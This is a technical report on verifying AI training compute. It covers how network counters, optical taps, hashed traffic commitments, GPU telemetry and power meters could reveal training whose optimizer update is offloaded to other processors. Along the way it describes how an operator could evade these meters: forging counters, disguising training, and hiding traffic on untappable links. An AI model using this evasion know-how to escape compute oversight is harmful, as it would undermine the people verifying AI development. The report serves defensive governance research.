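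Network cards and switches keep running totals of the bytes that each port sends and receives. The main weakness of these totals as evidence is that they don't separate traffic by destination. Accelerators in different servers usually exchange data by remote direct memory access, in which the network card moves data without involving the operating system. The operating system's traffic statistics can therefore miss this data, so a verifier needs the counters in the card's hardware. On InfiniBand networks, the original data counters have 32 bits, count in units of 4 bytes, and stop when they are full, at 17 GB. A port running at 100 GB/s would fill one in less than a fifth of a second. Newer equipment also has 64-bit counters, which don't have this limitation in practice.

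Many Ethernet switches can also produce flow records, which list the source, destination, byte count, and start and end times of each exchange. These records could show that a group of accelerators regularly sends data to a machine missing from the operator's declaration. To reduce their workload, switches often examine only a sample of packets, perhaps one in a thousand, which is accurate enough for large transfers. The 547 MB that each accelerator exchanges per step would fill about 130,000 packets of 4 KB, so the switch would sample about 130. A verifier could then estimate the volume to within about 9% for a single step, and much more closely for a whole day.

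Cloud providers already collect some of this data for commercial reasons. They record network bandwidth along with the chip-hours they bill, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms. These records cover only each provider's own customers, so they leave out companies that run their own data centers.

A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Cloud companies use DPUs to manage and isolate their customers' traffic, because a customer can control the server without controlling the card. A DPU could give a cloud provider reliable counts of what a customer sends. Those counts are less reliable for a verifier checking the provider itself, because the provider installs the DPU's software. The verifier would need some control over that software, or at least proof of which version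 is running.

### Taps on the cables

A verifier that doesn't want to depend on the operator's equipment can install network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, examines whether taps could cover an AI data center. On optical fiber, a passive tap is a splitter that diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to a receiver, without delaying or changing the data. An active tap receives and resends the data, so it can also smooth out the timing and rewrite the headers, either of which could carry hidden messages. This adds some delay, but Cankaya considers that acceptable at the edge of the data center, where users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token.

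Taps at the edge are cheap because so little traffic passes there. Cankaya calculates that 256 H100 GPUs answering requests with a language model would send out about 96 MB/s, which comes to about 600 Gb/s for 200,000 GPUs. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times that, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000. That is roughly 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at about $9.3 billion.

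An offloaded update would stand out on these links if the outside processor were at another site. The 512 accelerators in the example would send out 17 GB/s of gradients, while Cankaya calculates that the same number doing inference would send about 0.2 GB/s. However, if a meter measured only the total traffic for a site with 200,000 GPUs, the update would raise the reading by less than a quarter. Recording traffic separately for each group of servers would therefore help.

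Traffic volumes are far larger inside the building. Cankaya estimates that one group of 256 GPUs could exchange up to about 205 Tb/s with other groups, too much to record in full. The proposed solution is to put a splitter on every fiber and connect one fiber at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. This would cost about 0.2% of the data center's price. The cost could reach 1.5% at lower levels of the network, where the operator might first have to replace the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light. For the separate network that connects accelerators to storage, Cankaya gives two ranges, 0.3% to 0.5% and 0.6% to 0.75%. All these figures include only the cost of parts, not the physical security that would stop an operator from routing cables around the taps.

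Random sampling suits offloaded training because the traffic continues for weeks. If the equipment watched 256 fibers one at a time, for one second each, it would check each fiber about 340 times a day. It could easily miss a single large transfer but would be very unlikely to miss an exchange that recurred every few seconds.

A splitter also weakens the signal left on the fiber. Short connections often use multimode fiber, which is cheaper but has little light to spare. Cankaya finds that a passive tap would work there only if it took no more than 5% of the light and the cable ran directly between the two devices. Single-mode fiber, which operators use for longer connections, tolerates a 10% split. But based on measurements of Meta's optical links, Cankaya expects that a 10% loss of light would noticeably raise the failure rate across a large data center.

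Copper cables, which connect GPUs within a rack, are much harder to tap. At current speeds the signal can lose up to 45 decibels, a factor of about 30,000 in power, so a tap has to reconstruct the data and send it on instead of just diverting part of the signal. Cankaya considers two methods. Switch makers could add a monitoring output to their chips, which wouldn't slow the traffic but requires their cooperation. Makers of retimers, chips that restore a weakened signal, could do the same, but each retimer adds at least 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects either method to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

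This gap is growing as more GPUs fit into one copper-connected group. NVIDIA's current racks connect 72 GPUs by copper, and Cankaya expects that a planned 576-GPU system could by itself pretrain a model comparable to today's most advanced ones. In that case, no gradients would have to cross an optical link. Google's largest groups of accelerators contain more than 9,000 chips, so taps that covered only the links between groups could miss an entire training run.

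### Committing traffic to a later audit

A byte count shows that data crossed a link, but an operator could offer an innocent explanation for it. Taps can make such explanations checkable by hashing the traffic. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same string. In Cankaya's design, the process works as follows:

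1. The tap separates the content of each message from its headers, computes a hash of the content and adds the time.
2. It signs this record and enters it in a log that the verifier trusts. The operator keeps the content itself.
3. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator supplies the data to a secure group of computers, which hashes it again to confirm that it matches.
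5. These computers check the data against the operator's declaration, for example by re-running the declared job and comparing the results.

The operator can't later change its account of what was sent, because only the original data will match the hash. If an accelerator sent a gradient to an outside processor, the operator would have to produce that gradient or fail the check. The verifier receives only hashes and headers, which protects the operator's trade secrets. The operator can also put a passive splitter on the tap's output, recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

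Cankaya estimates that reading the headers and hashing the contents of a 400 Gb/s link would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Financial firms already use similar equipment, and Germany's stock exchange has installed dozens of FPGA devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps.

Storage is a bigger problem. An operator could keep everything that crosses the edge of the data center, but not all the gradients and activations that cross the internal network. It also may not be able to recreate them exactly, since repeating a computation on GPUs often gives slightly different numbers, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. Cankaya therefore suggests that internal taps could store the few samples they take, so that the verifier could check whether a repeated computation comes close enough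 to the stored sample.

Encryption would hide the content of the traffic from a tap, but not its volume or timing. Encrypted data is about as large as the original, so meters that only count bytes would still record a 140 GB gradient as about 140 GB. Auditing the content would require the keys, which the operator usually has and could hand over later. But Cankaya notes that the keys may never leave the chips under confidential computing, a feature that protects data even from the server's owner. NVIDIA plans to extend this protection across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, but most AI chip makers don't encrypt the links between their chips.

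### Which meter would see which split

The table shows which meters could register an exchange between a governed accelerator and an outside processor, depending on where the outside processor is.

| Outside processor | Accelerator's counters | Network cards and switches | Optical taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU in the same server, over PCIe | Yes | No | No |
| CPU on the same board, over NVLink-C2C | Yes | No | No |
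| Processor in the same rack, over copper NVLink | Yes | NVSwitch only | No |
| Server elsewhere in the building, over fiber | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a tap lies on the route |
| Computer at another site | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the edge |

The most practical form of offloading is also the hardest to meter independently. An operator who moves only the optimizer update off the accelerators can run it on the CPUs already in their servers, so a meter on the network card would miss the traffic. On a PCIe link, a verifier might be able to insert a device at the connector, as engineers do when they test hardware. NVLink-C2C runs through the circuit board and has no cable to tap, so the only existing meters on that link are the counters in the two chips it connects.

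Moving the backward pass outside would be easier to detect. The GPUs or similar chips it requires would usually be in separate servers, so its traffic would probably cross network cards, switches and optical cables. In the example, it would produce between 19 and 225 times as much traffic as the offloaded update. Moving some of the layers outside would send traffic along the same route, but only about half as much as the offloaded update.

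Even when the offloaded data stays inside each server, a large training run sends other traffic over the network, because accelerators in different servers must combine their gradients before the update. If the 512 accelerators in the example each held a full copy of the model, the reduce-scatter alone would move about 140 GB per accelerator per step, about 250 times what each one would exchange with its CPU. Dividing the model among the accelerators in other ways would reduce this figure but add other exchanges. A verifier could therefore find signs of the training run on the network without seeing the link to the CPU. Those signs would not reveal that an outside processor was involved, and a run that fit within one server or copper-connected rack would produce no such network traffic.

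### Who reports the number

NVML and DCGM run on the server, which the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. They add that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no built-in way to keep a sealed log of their own use. If they are right, a low reading from an uncooperative operator is weak evidence that traffic was low.

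NVIDIA built the NVLink counters to help owners manage their machines, and owners have no reason to deceive themselves. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* describes a function, no longer supported, that let software on the server freeze the counters. While it worked, the party under inspection could have stopped the meter with an ordinary command. Ansari rates reusing existing counters as the cheapest way to meter AI chips and the weakest against an adversary.

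Monfared and colleagues avoid the counters by sending the GPU computing tasks of known difficulty and timing how long it takes to return results. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer, so the response time can indicate how much spare capacity it has, but it doesn't measure the bytes on a link.

Making the counters trustworthy would require protection at every stage between the link and the verifier. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes most of the necessary parts. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, so the operator can't install a version that reports false counts. Rollback protection stops the operator from reinstalling an older version with known flaws. To protect readings on their way to the verifier, the chip could number each one and sign it with a secret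 key that never leaves the hardware. The server couldn't alter a reading without invalidating its signature, and if it withheld one, the verifier would notice the missing number.

Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are harder to alter if they stay within the chip. They consider plugging a monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot to read the GPU's memory, but warn that a skilled operator might falsify the data as it passes through the components between the two. A device on the link between a CPU and a GPU would need a guarantee that no traffic bypassed it.

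For stronger assurance, Petrie and Aarne propose a guarantee processor, a small computer in a tamper-evident case that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. In their most secure design, data going to or from the accelerator passes through this processor, so it doesn't rely on the accelerator's own counters. They suggest that other companies could build it by modifying the network card, without help from the accelerator's manufacturer. However, a processor in the network card would monitor only network traffic, so it would miss an update offloaded to the server's CPU. Covering that exchange would also require a guarantee processor on the PCIe or NVLink-C2C connection. Ansari notes that no one has yet published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its data passed through such a device.

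None of these protections is complete. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that physical attacks can defeat secure boot. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's and AMD's processors and found low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA says the feature is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. But a verifier may not need perfect protection. Petrie and Aarne argue that checking past use requires only that tampering with many devices would leave evidence. An operator who offloaded a large run would have to falsify the counters on hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and inspectors could examine a random selection of them.

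Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would displace older ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began designing the new ones. Firmware updates and added devices could arrive sooner but would be easier to attack. Ansari therefore recommends using the existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and guarantee processors where the parties trust each other less.

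## Recognising a training step from the timing of traffic

Other work could move as many bytes in a day as an offloaded update does, but the training run in the worked example repeats the same exchange every 8.2 seconds. A meter that records when bytes cross a link, as well as how many, could show this repetition.

Once a verifier can separate the steps, the bytes sent out in each one give the number of parameters, $N$, and the length of the step gives the batch size, $B$. Accelerators that together perform $F$ FLOP per second complete $FT$ FLOP in a step of $T$ seconds, and the two passes of a dense model need about $6NB$, so

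$$B = \frac{FT}{6N} \text{ tokens.}$$

The verifier could compare both figures with the operator's declaration. If the operator in the example had declared that it was fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, each step should send out 14 GB, not 140 GB.

### The rhythm of an offloaded update

An 8.2-second step has roughly 2.7 seconds of forward pass and 5.5 seconds of backward pass. An accelerator has no new gradient to send during the forward pass. The backward pass produces the gradient one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, and the new weights return once the CPU has computed them. In each step, an accelerator sends 273 MB and receives 273 MB. This exchange would occur about 370,000 times over the 35-day run and hardly change in size, because the number of parameters stays the same.

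The ratio of incoming to outgoing bytes gives some indication of how the operator has split the work. It is two to one if the CPU returns 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, or if the CPU's memory holds the 16-bit weights and supplies them separately for each pass. Timing could distinguish these two arrangements, though a byte count couldn't, because the weights arrive once per step, after the update, in the first arrangement and during both passes in the second.

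The software determines how sharp the bursts are. If an accelerator waited for the backward pass to finish, it could send the whole gradient in one 4-millisecond burst. Offloading software usually overlaps transfer with computation to reduce idle time, sending each layer's gradient while the accelerator works on the next layer. With 80 layers, the accelerator would send a 3.4 MB burst every 68 milliseconds. Traffic would average about 50 MB/s during the backward pass and zero during the forward pass, so the 8.2-second rhythm would still be visible.

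Transfers can spread out further if the new weights arrive a step late, as in the delayed version that Ren and colleagues tested. In the extreme case, each direction would carry a steady 33 MB/s and the rhythm would disappear. The verifier could then rely only on the volume and the balance between directions, but neither depends on how the software schedules the transfers.

A repeated volume is therefore a safer sign of training than a peak of a certain height. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) also uses total volume rather than peak rate, in this case to find faulty links in training clusters, because machines that start late alter the total less. In data-parallel training, the same machines combine gradients of the same size at every step, so each switch port should carry nearly the same volume each time, and a change in that volume suggests a fault. In a simulated network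 of 48 switches, the method reliably detected faults that affected as little as 1% of a link's traffic.

That result suggests volumes repeat very closely from step to step, at least in simulation. However, *FlowPulse* has the training software label the relevant packets with the step number and give them priority over other traffic. A verifier couldn't count on an operator's software to do this honestly, so it would have to find the boundaries between steps from the traffic itself, even when other transfers are mixed in.

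### How often a meter has to report

To show a repeating pattern, a meter must take more than two readings per cycle. An 8.2-second cycle therefore needs readings less than 4.1 seconds apart. Polling once a second gives about eight readings per cycle, which is enough. Polling every 15 seconds is too slow and can mislead, because the readings would show a false cycle of about 88 seconds.

Each NVML reading covers only 20 milliseconds, so it would miss most single bursts, but the traffic is easier to catch when it overlaps with the backward pass. If each of the 80 layers sent its own burst, a reading during the backward pass would have about a 30% chance of including one, and a monitor that polled once a second would catch one or two bursts in a typical step.

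The difference between two readings of a running total gives only the average traffic over the time between them. If the readings are exactly one cycle apart, every difference is the same and the rhythm disappears. Reading the total once a second would preserve the pattern in the example well.

Many real training runs have shorter steps than the example. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers steps of between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, and uses simulations to test how often a meter must take readings to detect them. The meter reads a facility's electrical power, but the same arithmetic applies to bytes on a link. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected nearly all the simulated training runs, while one that took a single reading a second detected only 33%. The detection rate was still 94% when each reading was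 averaged over half a second, but it fell to 32% when each was averaged over a full second.

Two readings a second are too few to show the fastest of these rhythms directly. The method still worked because those rhythms appeared at false, lower frequencies, where the detector could find them. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter with a sharp filter against false frequencies would remove the fast rhythms, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to detect them.

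### Reading training from network traffic

Network engineers already use the regularity of training traffic to find out why a run has slowed down. Cloud platforms often have no access to the software inside a customer's job, but diagnostic software can do much of the diagnosis from flow records alone. It identifies which machines belong to the same training job, infers how the job divides the model among them, and reconstructs when each step started and ended. If an outside processor were in another server, the same analysis could show that its exchanges were synchronised with the training steps.

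The timing of traffic can reveal a training step because training traffic follows predictable patterns. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), which proposes a way to configure optical networks for training, says that training traffic comes in bursts but is predictable in detail. In an ordinary cloud data center, the total traffic is predictable but individual exchanges are largely random. *HyGra* (2026), a network simulator, relies on a similar pattern. When a job divides a model's layers among servers, the bandwidth used between them rises and falls in a regular cycle.

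Training traffic is regular enough that a simulator can skip parts of it with little loss of accuracy. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that training produces many flows of equal size, some several gigabytes, because the accelerators exchange parameters or gradients at fixed intervals. Skipping the periods when these flows were steady made a simulation of GPT training run 120 times as fast and changed the time flows took to finish by only 1% on average. For a mixture-of-experts model, the simulation ran 60 times as fast.

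*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) mostly covers jobs that split a model among GPUs in several ways at once, but it also reports that training with ZeRO, the sharding method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, is similarly predictable. This is the paper's most relevant finding for offloading because ZeRO-Offload extends ZeRO, so its traffic is probably similarly regular.

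All of this evidence concerns cooperative operators who are training openly. The engineers want to simulate networks, speed up jobs or find faults. They already know that the traffic comes from training, so they don't need to measure how often a flow-based method would mistake other work for training. A verifier would need to know this before accusing anyone. The engineers also study traffic between accelerators, mostly across networks, rather than traffic between a GPU and the CPU in its own server.

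### Recognising training from GPU telemetry

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether a monitor can recognise training on a GPU. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML readings once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the PCIe traffic in each direction. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

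They had good reason to record changes over time. In a separate test on an H100, they looked only at the ratio of computation to memory access, which engineers often use to characterise a program. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so relying on a single figure of this kind would mean mistaking many permitted jobs for training.

The classifier works on windows of readings, usually 30 seconds long. From each window it computes 166 features, such as the average power, how much it varies, and whether it repeats. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. In the version intended for practical use, one random forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second uses the shape and rhythm of the readings rather than absolute levels of power or memory,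 so that an operator can't mislead it simply by matching the usual power draw of inference.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on runs they had kept out of its training data, and it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that came from AI training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on that model was still above 99%, so a verifier may not need to collect new examples for every chip.

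False alarms would still be a problem. If 10,000 GPUs were doing only permitted work, the classifier would flag about 300 of them in any one window. Combining windows over hours would help if the errors were independent, but some kinds of permitted job might trigger the same error in every window.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier on them, covering 20 families of disguise. In the fairest test, against families it had never encountered, the classifier detected disguised training on several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. It was least reliable against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked, detecting between 43% and 87% of them, and low-rank training was the hardest to detect. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, but a verifier won't always have such examples.

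These results are encouraging for monitoring in general, but they are weak evidence about offloading. All the runs took place on single servers with at most eight GPUs, so none involved traffic between servers. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator can't alter the counters, which today's GPUs don't guarantee.

Rahman and Tajdari report no result for PCIe traffic alone. Of the classifier's 166 features, 27 describe PCIe traffic, including its average rate, its spread and the combined total of both directions. The features that measure rhythm use only power, memory and how busy the GPU is, so no feature measures the repeated two-way exchange that an offloaded update would produce. The contribution of PCIe traffic is also unknown, because the chart that the paper calls an analysis of which features mattered most actually shows detection rates for each family of disguise. Rahman and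 Tajdari also say the classifier recognised NVLink traffic from sharded training, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so it could only have detected this traffic indirectly, for example through changes in power.

They describe no run with an offloaded update either, but one of their side experiments is relevant. They plugged a desktop computer into a smart power meter and compared its total power with the power the GPU reported. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew about 70 to 80 watts. Four families of disguise kept the CPU busy, which raised this to between 180 and 230 watts. The GPU's readings did not reflect the CPU's activity, although the classifier still caught most of these runs from other signs. An offloaded update would also make the CPU work hard once per step, so a verifier could compare the power of the whole server with the traffic between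 CPU and GPU.

Power measurements give a further reason to measure that traffic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and taking 10 million readings a second. An inspector could own the probe, so it doesn't depend on the operator's software. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, a classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits the update more than computation does, so the GPU's power drops briefly in a characteristic way.

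If the CPU does the update, the GPU might still draw less power while it waits for new weights, but the drop could look different, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this case. The two passes would still run on the GPU and use the same energy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that for the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, wherever the update runs. A power-based classifier might therefore still recognise a run with an offloaded update, but perhaps less reliably than these figures suggest. Traffic would be most useful in this case, because moving the update off the GPU creates the exchange of gradients and weights.

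None of these studies measures the traffic of an offloaded update for verification. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by training the same model with the update on the GPU and then on the CPU, running inference on the same server, and recording PCIe traffic at several polling rates. The results would show how regular the exchange is and how often ordinary inference produces a similar pattern.

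### Following a rhythm that drifts

A search for traffic that repeats exactly every 8.2 seconds would probably fail on a real run, because step times vary. Every step waits for the slowest accelerator, so one slow component delays all the accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements from production clusters in which overheating chips, busy CPUs and congested links cut training speed by tens of percent, for periods from tens of seconds to hours. Over a day, temperature changes alter the speed by another 1% or 2%.

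Their solution comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that changes pitch. They apply it to the power consumption of a whole data center. Accelerators draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, so power rises and falls once per step. The method works as follows:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
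2. For each frame, it computes how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compares each frequency with the typical level in that frame.
3. It looks for a path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that stays on strong fluctuations without jumping around.

The score of the best path is

$$V = \frac{1}{n} \max_{k_1, \dots, k_n} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{k_j, j} - \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{n} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right].$$

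Here $n$ is the number of frames and $k_j$ is the frequency that the path uses in frame $j$. $L_{k_j,j}$ is the logarithm of how far the fluctuation at that frequency exceeds the typical level. The second sum penalises changes in frequency, with $\lambda$ set to 1. A training run whose rhythm drifts slowly gets a high score because the path can follow the drift. Inference fluctuates at many frequencies at once, so no smooth path scores well. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without checking every path.

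Kimpson and colleagues compared this tracker with a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, and set both to raise a false alarm in 1% of recordings without the main training run. The fixed-frequency test found 98% of training runs when the average rhythm was perfectly stable, 59% when it typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it wandered by 0.4. The tracker found every run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5.

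The tracker also withstood most of the disguises tested. The most effective one hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but combining the evidence from a full day caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same error by 93%. It is unknown whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

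The main weakness of this evidence is that the power recordings are synthetic. The simulated training follows published measurements, including a drop of about 30% in power while accelerators communicate. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. If real inference had a stronger rhythm than in their model, the tracker would raise more false alarms, because it detects a regular schedule, which is not necessarily training.

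The same method could work on link traffic, with bytes per second in place of watts. Slower steps would require longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about 16 steps if each lasts one second, but only about two if each lasts 8.2 seconds. To keep 16 steps in each frame and the same number of frames, the verifier would need 131-second frames and a recording of about 41 minutes, which is short compared with a run of several weeks.

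Traffic has an advantage over power when training steps vary in length. The rhythm becomes less regular, but an offloaded update still sends the same number of bytes in each direction. A verifier could therefore look for exchanges of equal size instead of equal spacing, much as Krebs and colleagues compare the volume at each port. This would work best with frequent readings of a running total of bytes.

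A verifier can install a power meter outside the operator's control, which it can't do with the counters on the link between a CPU and a GPU. A verifier with both could check whether the power readings and traffic counts showed the same rhythm and drifted together. An operator who replayed an old traffic record would then have to find one that matched that day's delays.

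## Permitted traffic that resembles offloading

An exchange of equal size in every training step is good evidence of an offloaded update only if permitted work rarely produces the same pattern. In the worked example, each accelerator sends 273 MB and receives 273 MB every 8.2 seconds for five weeks. Accelerators often move far more data than this for ordinary reasons. Most of those transfers differ from an offloaded update in direction or regularity, but declared training that uses offloading may not differ at all.

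### Inference caches in host memory

When a language model answers a request, it first reads the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). In each layer, the model stores vectors called keys and values for every token, because later tokens need them. This store is the KV cache. In a common design, each token adds

$$2 \times L \times H \times d_h \times P \text{ bytes}$$

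to it, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value pairs per layer, $d_h$ the length of each vector and $P$ the number of bytes per number. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 516 KB per token for Llama-3.1-405B and 192 KB for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, needs 70 KB.

Long conversations soon fill a GPU's memory, so many services move caches to CPU memory and fetch them when the user returns. If a user asks Llama-3.1-405B a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document that the model has already processed, 33 GB of cache must cross PCIe. This takes about half a second, while computing the new tokens takes about 13 milliseconds. A verifier therefore can't identify training just by looking for heavy traffic between CPU and GPU.

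The size of these transfers varies with what users do. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations that the paper analyses, half of turns would reuse more than 3,200 cached tokens, and a tenth would reuse more than 30,000. For Llama-3.1-405B, caches of those sizes take up 1.7 GB and 15 GB. When many users ask about the same document, its cache goes out to CPU memory once and comes back many times, so most of the traffic flows towards the GPU.

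Coding agents produce more balanced traffic. *CacheWise* (2026) describes servers that move an idle session's cache to CPU memory and bring it back when the session resumes. Over a day, the bytes in each direction could be nearly equal, as they are for an offloaded update. But cache sizes and resume times vary between sessions, so readings taken every second or so would show an irregular pattern.

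A verifier who watched this traffic only briefly could still mistake it for offloading. In tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, *Building py-kvcache* (2026) recorded 21 copies between GPU and CPU for each warm-up request with a 40,000-token prompt. The copies took 9 milliseconds on average at a measured 24 to 26 GB/s, so each carried roughly 230 MB, close to the 273 MB of gradients in the example. Their size depends on how many tokens the software processes at once, so one long prompt can produce a series of similar bursts. A verifier would have to watch several requests to see the pattern change.

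Some newer systems also fetch parts of the cache at every decoding step. *OasisKV* (2026) predicts which entries the next token will need and brings them in from CPU memory while the GPU works on the current token. This traffic is fairly regular, but it flows mainly into the GPU and repeats with every generated token, much more often than most training steps do.

### Inference caches sent between servers

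Large services often run prefill and decode on separate servers, because prefill needs fast computation and decode needs fast memory. The cache that prefill produces then has to cross the network. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured about 60 Gb/s of cache from eight H200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5 on prompts of 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 512 GPUs would send out 3.8 Tb/s, or about 930 MB/s each. The offloaded update in the example sends out only 33 MB/s per accelerator.

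Newer models can produce much less cache because many use layers whose stored state doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. For one such model, Ring-2.5-1T, the paper estimates that 512 GPUs would send about 170 Gb/s, or 21 GB/s. The 512 accelerators in the example would send 17 GB/s of gradients, so total volume could hardly distinguish cache traffic from gradient traffic.

The direction of traffic could distinguish this kind of inference from offloaded training. Prefill servers send the key-value cache to decode servers, and nothing of similar size returns. An offloaded update would bring back as many bytes as it sent if the weights and gradients used the same number format.

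The size and destination of the transfers would also help distinguish cache traffic from gradients. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) notes that the cache crosses once per request and that its size doesn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Requests arrive in bursts and vary greatly in length, so the volume changes from one transfer to the next. The receiving server can change too. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) cites data from Alibaba's production systems in which the least busy group of decode GPUs changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute windows. A service that balances its load would send requests to the new group. Gradients, by contrast, normally go to the same processor at every step, because that processor holds the optimizer state.

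The shape of the bursts is less useful for distinguishing permitted traffic from offloading. The same paper describes a system that sends the cache layer by layer during prefill, much as offloading software sends gradients during the backward pass.

### Loading, streaming and refreshing weights

Loading a model moves 2 bytes per parameter into the accelerators, or 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. Each step of an offloaded update returns the same amount of weight data, but loading happens once and sends no gradients out of the accelerators.

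If a model is too large for GPU memory, an inference server can keep the weights in CPU memory and stream them in for every forward pass. This traffic is as regular as training traffic, and a verifier could also work out the number of parameters from its volume. A verifier who looked only for repeated transfers of equal size would mistake it for training. The only clear difference is that inference sends almost nothing back to the CPU.

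Streaming makes sense only when each pass does enough work to cover the transfer time. Lian and colleagues calculate that on a GH200, a forward pass needs at least four sequences of 1,024 tokens for computation to take more than 60% of the total time. They assume the CPU-GPU link runs at its full 450 GB/s in one direction. PCIe is much slower, so batches would have to be larger.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, involves another kind of weight transfer. Some accelerators may generate answers while others train the model and regularly send the generators new weights. On the generators' links, this traffic looks like the weights returning from an offloaded update, but the generators send back text instead of gradients. A verifier should still ask about these transfers, because they mean that another processor is training the model. Some systems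 use the same GPUs for both jobs and move the optimizer state to CPU memory while they generate answers, which produces large, regular transfers in both directions.

Developers also save checkpoints, copies of a run's state from which they can restart it after a failure. A full checkpoint of the example model, with 16-bit weights and the optimizer state, would take up about 980 GB. This data leaves the accelerators at long intervals and normally returns only after a failure. If the CPU already holds the optimizer state, it can write most of the checkpoint without using the accelerator's link.

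### Declared training that uses offloading

The hardest traffic to distinguish comes from developers who use offloading openly. In *ZenFlow*, Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured ZeRO-Offload as it fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on four A100 GPUs. In each step, 14 GB of gradients went to the CPU and 14 GB of weights came back, as the formula predicts. A step took about 7 seconds, so each GPU exchanged about 1 GB/s with the CPU. That is 15 times the rate in the example, mainly because the fine-tuning used much smaller batches.

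Offloading increased the time per step from half a second to 7 seconds, and the GPUs were idle for up to 5 of those seconds. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to change how offloading works, and those changes affect its traffic.

Lan and colleagues found that the largest 1% of gradients made up about 90% of the sum of squared gradients. Their system, ZenFlow, uses the GPU to update the parameters that have the largest gradients. It sends the other gradients to the CPU every step but brings updated weights back only every fourth step. If the GPU keeps 10% of the parameters, average traffic falls from 28 GB to about 16 GB per step, and the GPU sends four times as many bytes as it receives. Accuracy was mostly similar, and training ran up to five times as fast. ZenFlow is now part of DeepSpeed, so a routine software change could alter the traffic of a declared job.

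For the much faster NVLink-C2C, Lian and colleagues chose to send 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They found that converting between the two formats on the CPU took about twice as long as converting on the GPU and sending the larger 32-bit versions. Their system therefore moves up to 8 bytes per parameter per step, twice ZeRO-Offload's minimum. A verifier who assumed 16-bit gradients would estimate twice the true number of parameters.

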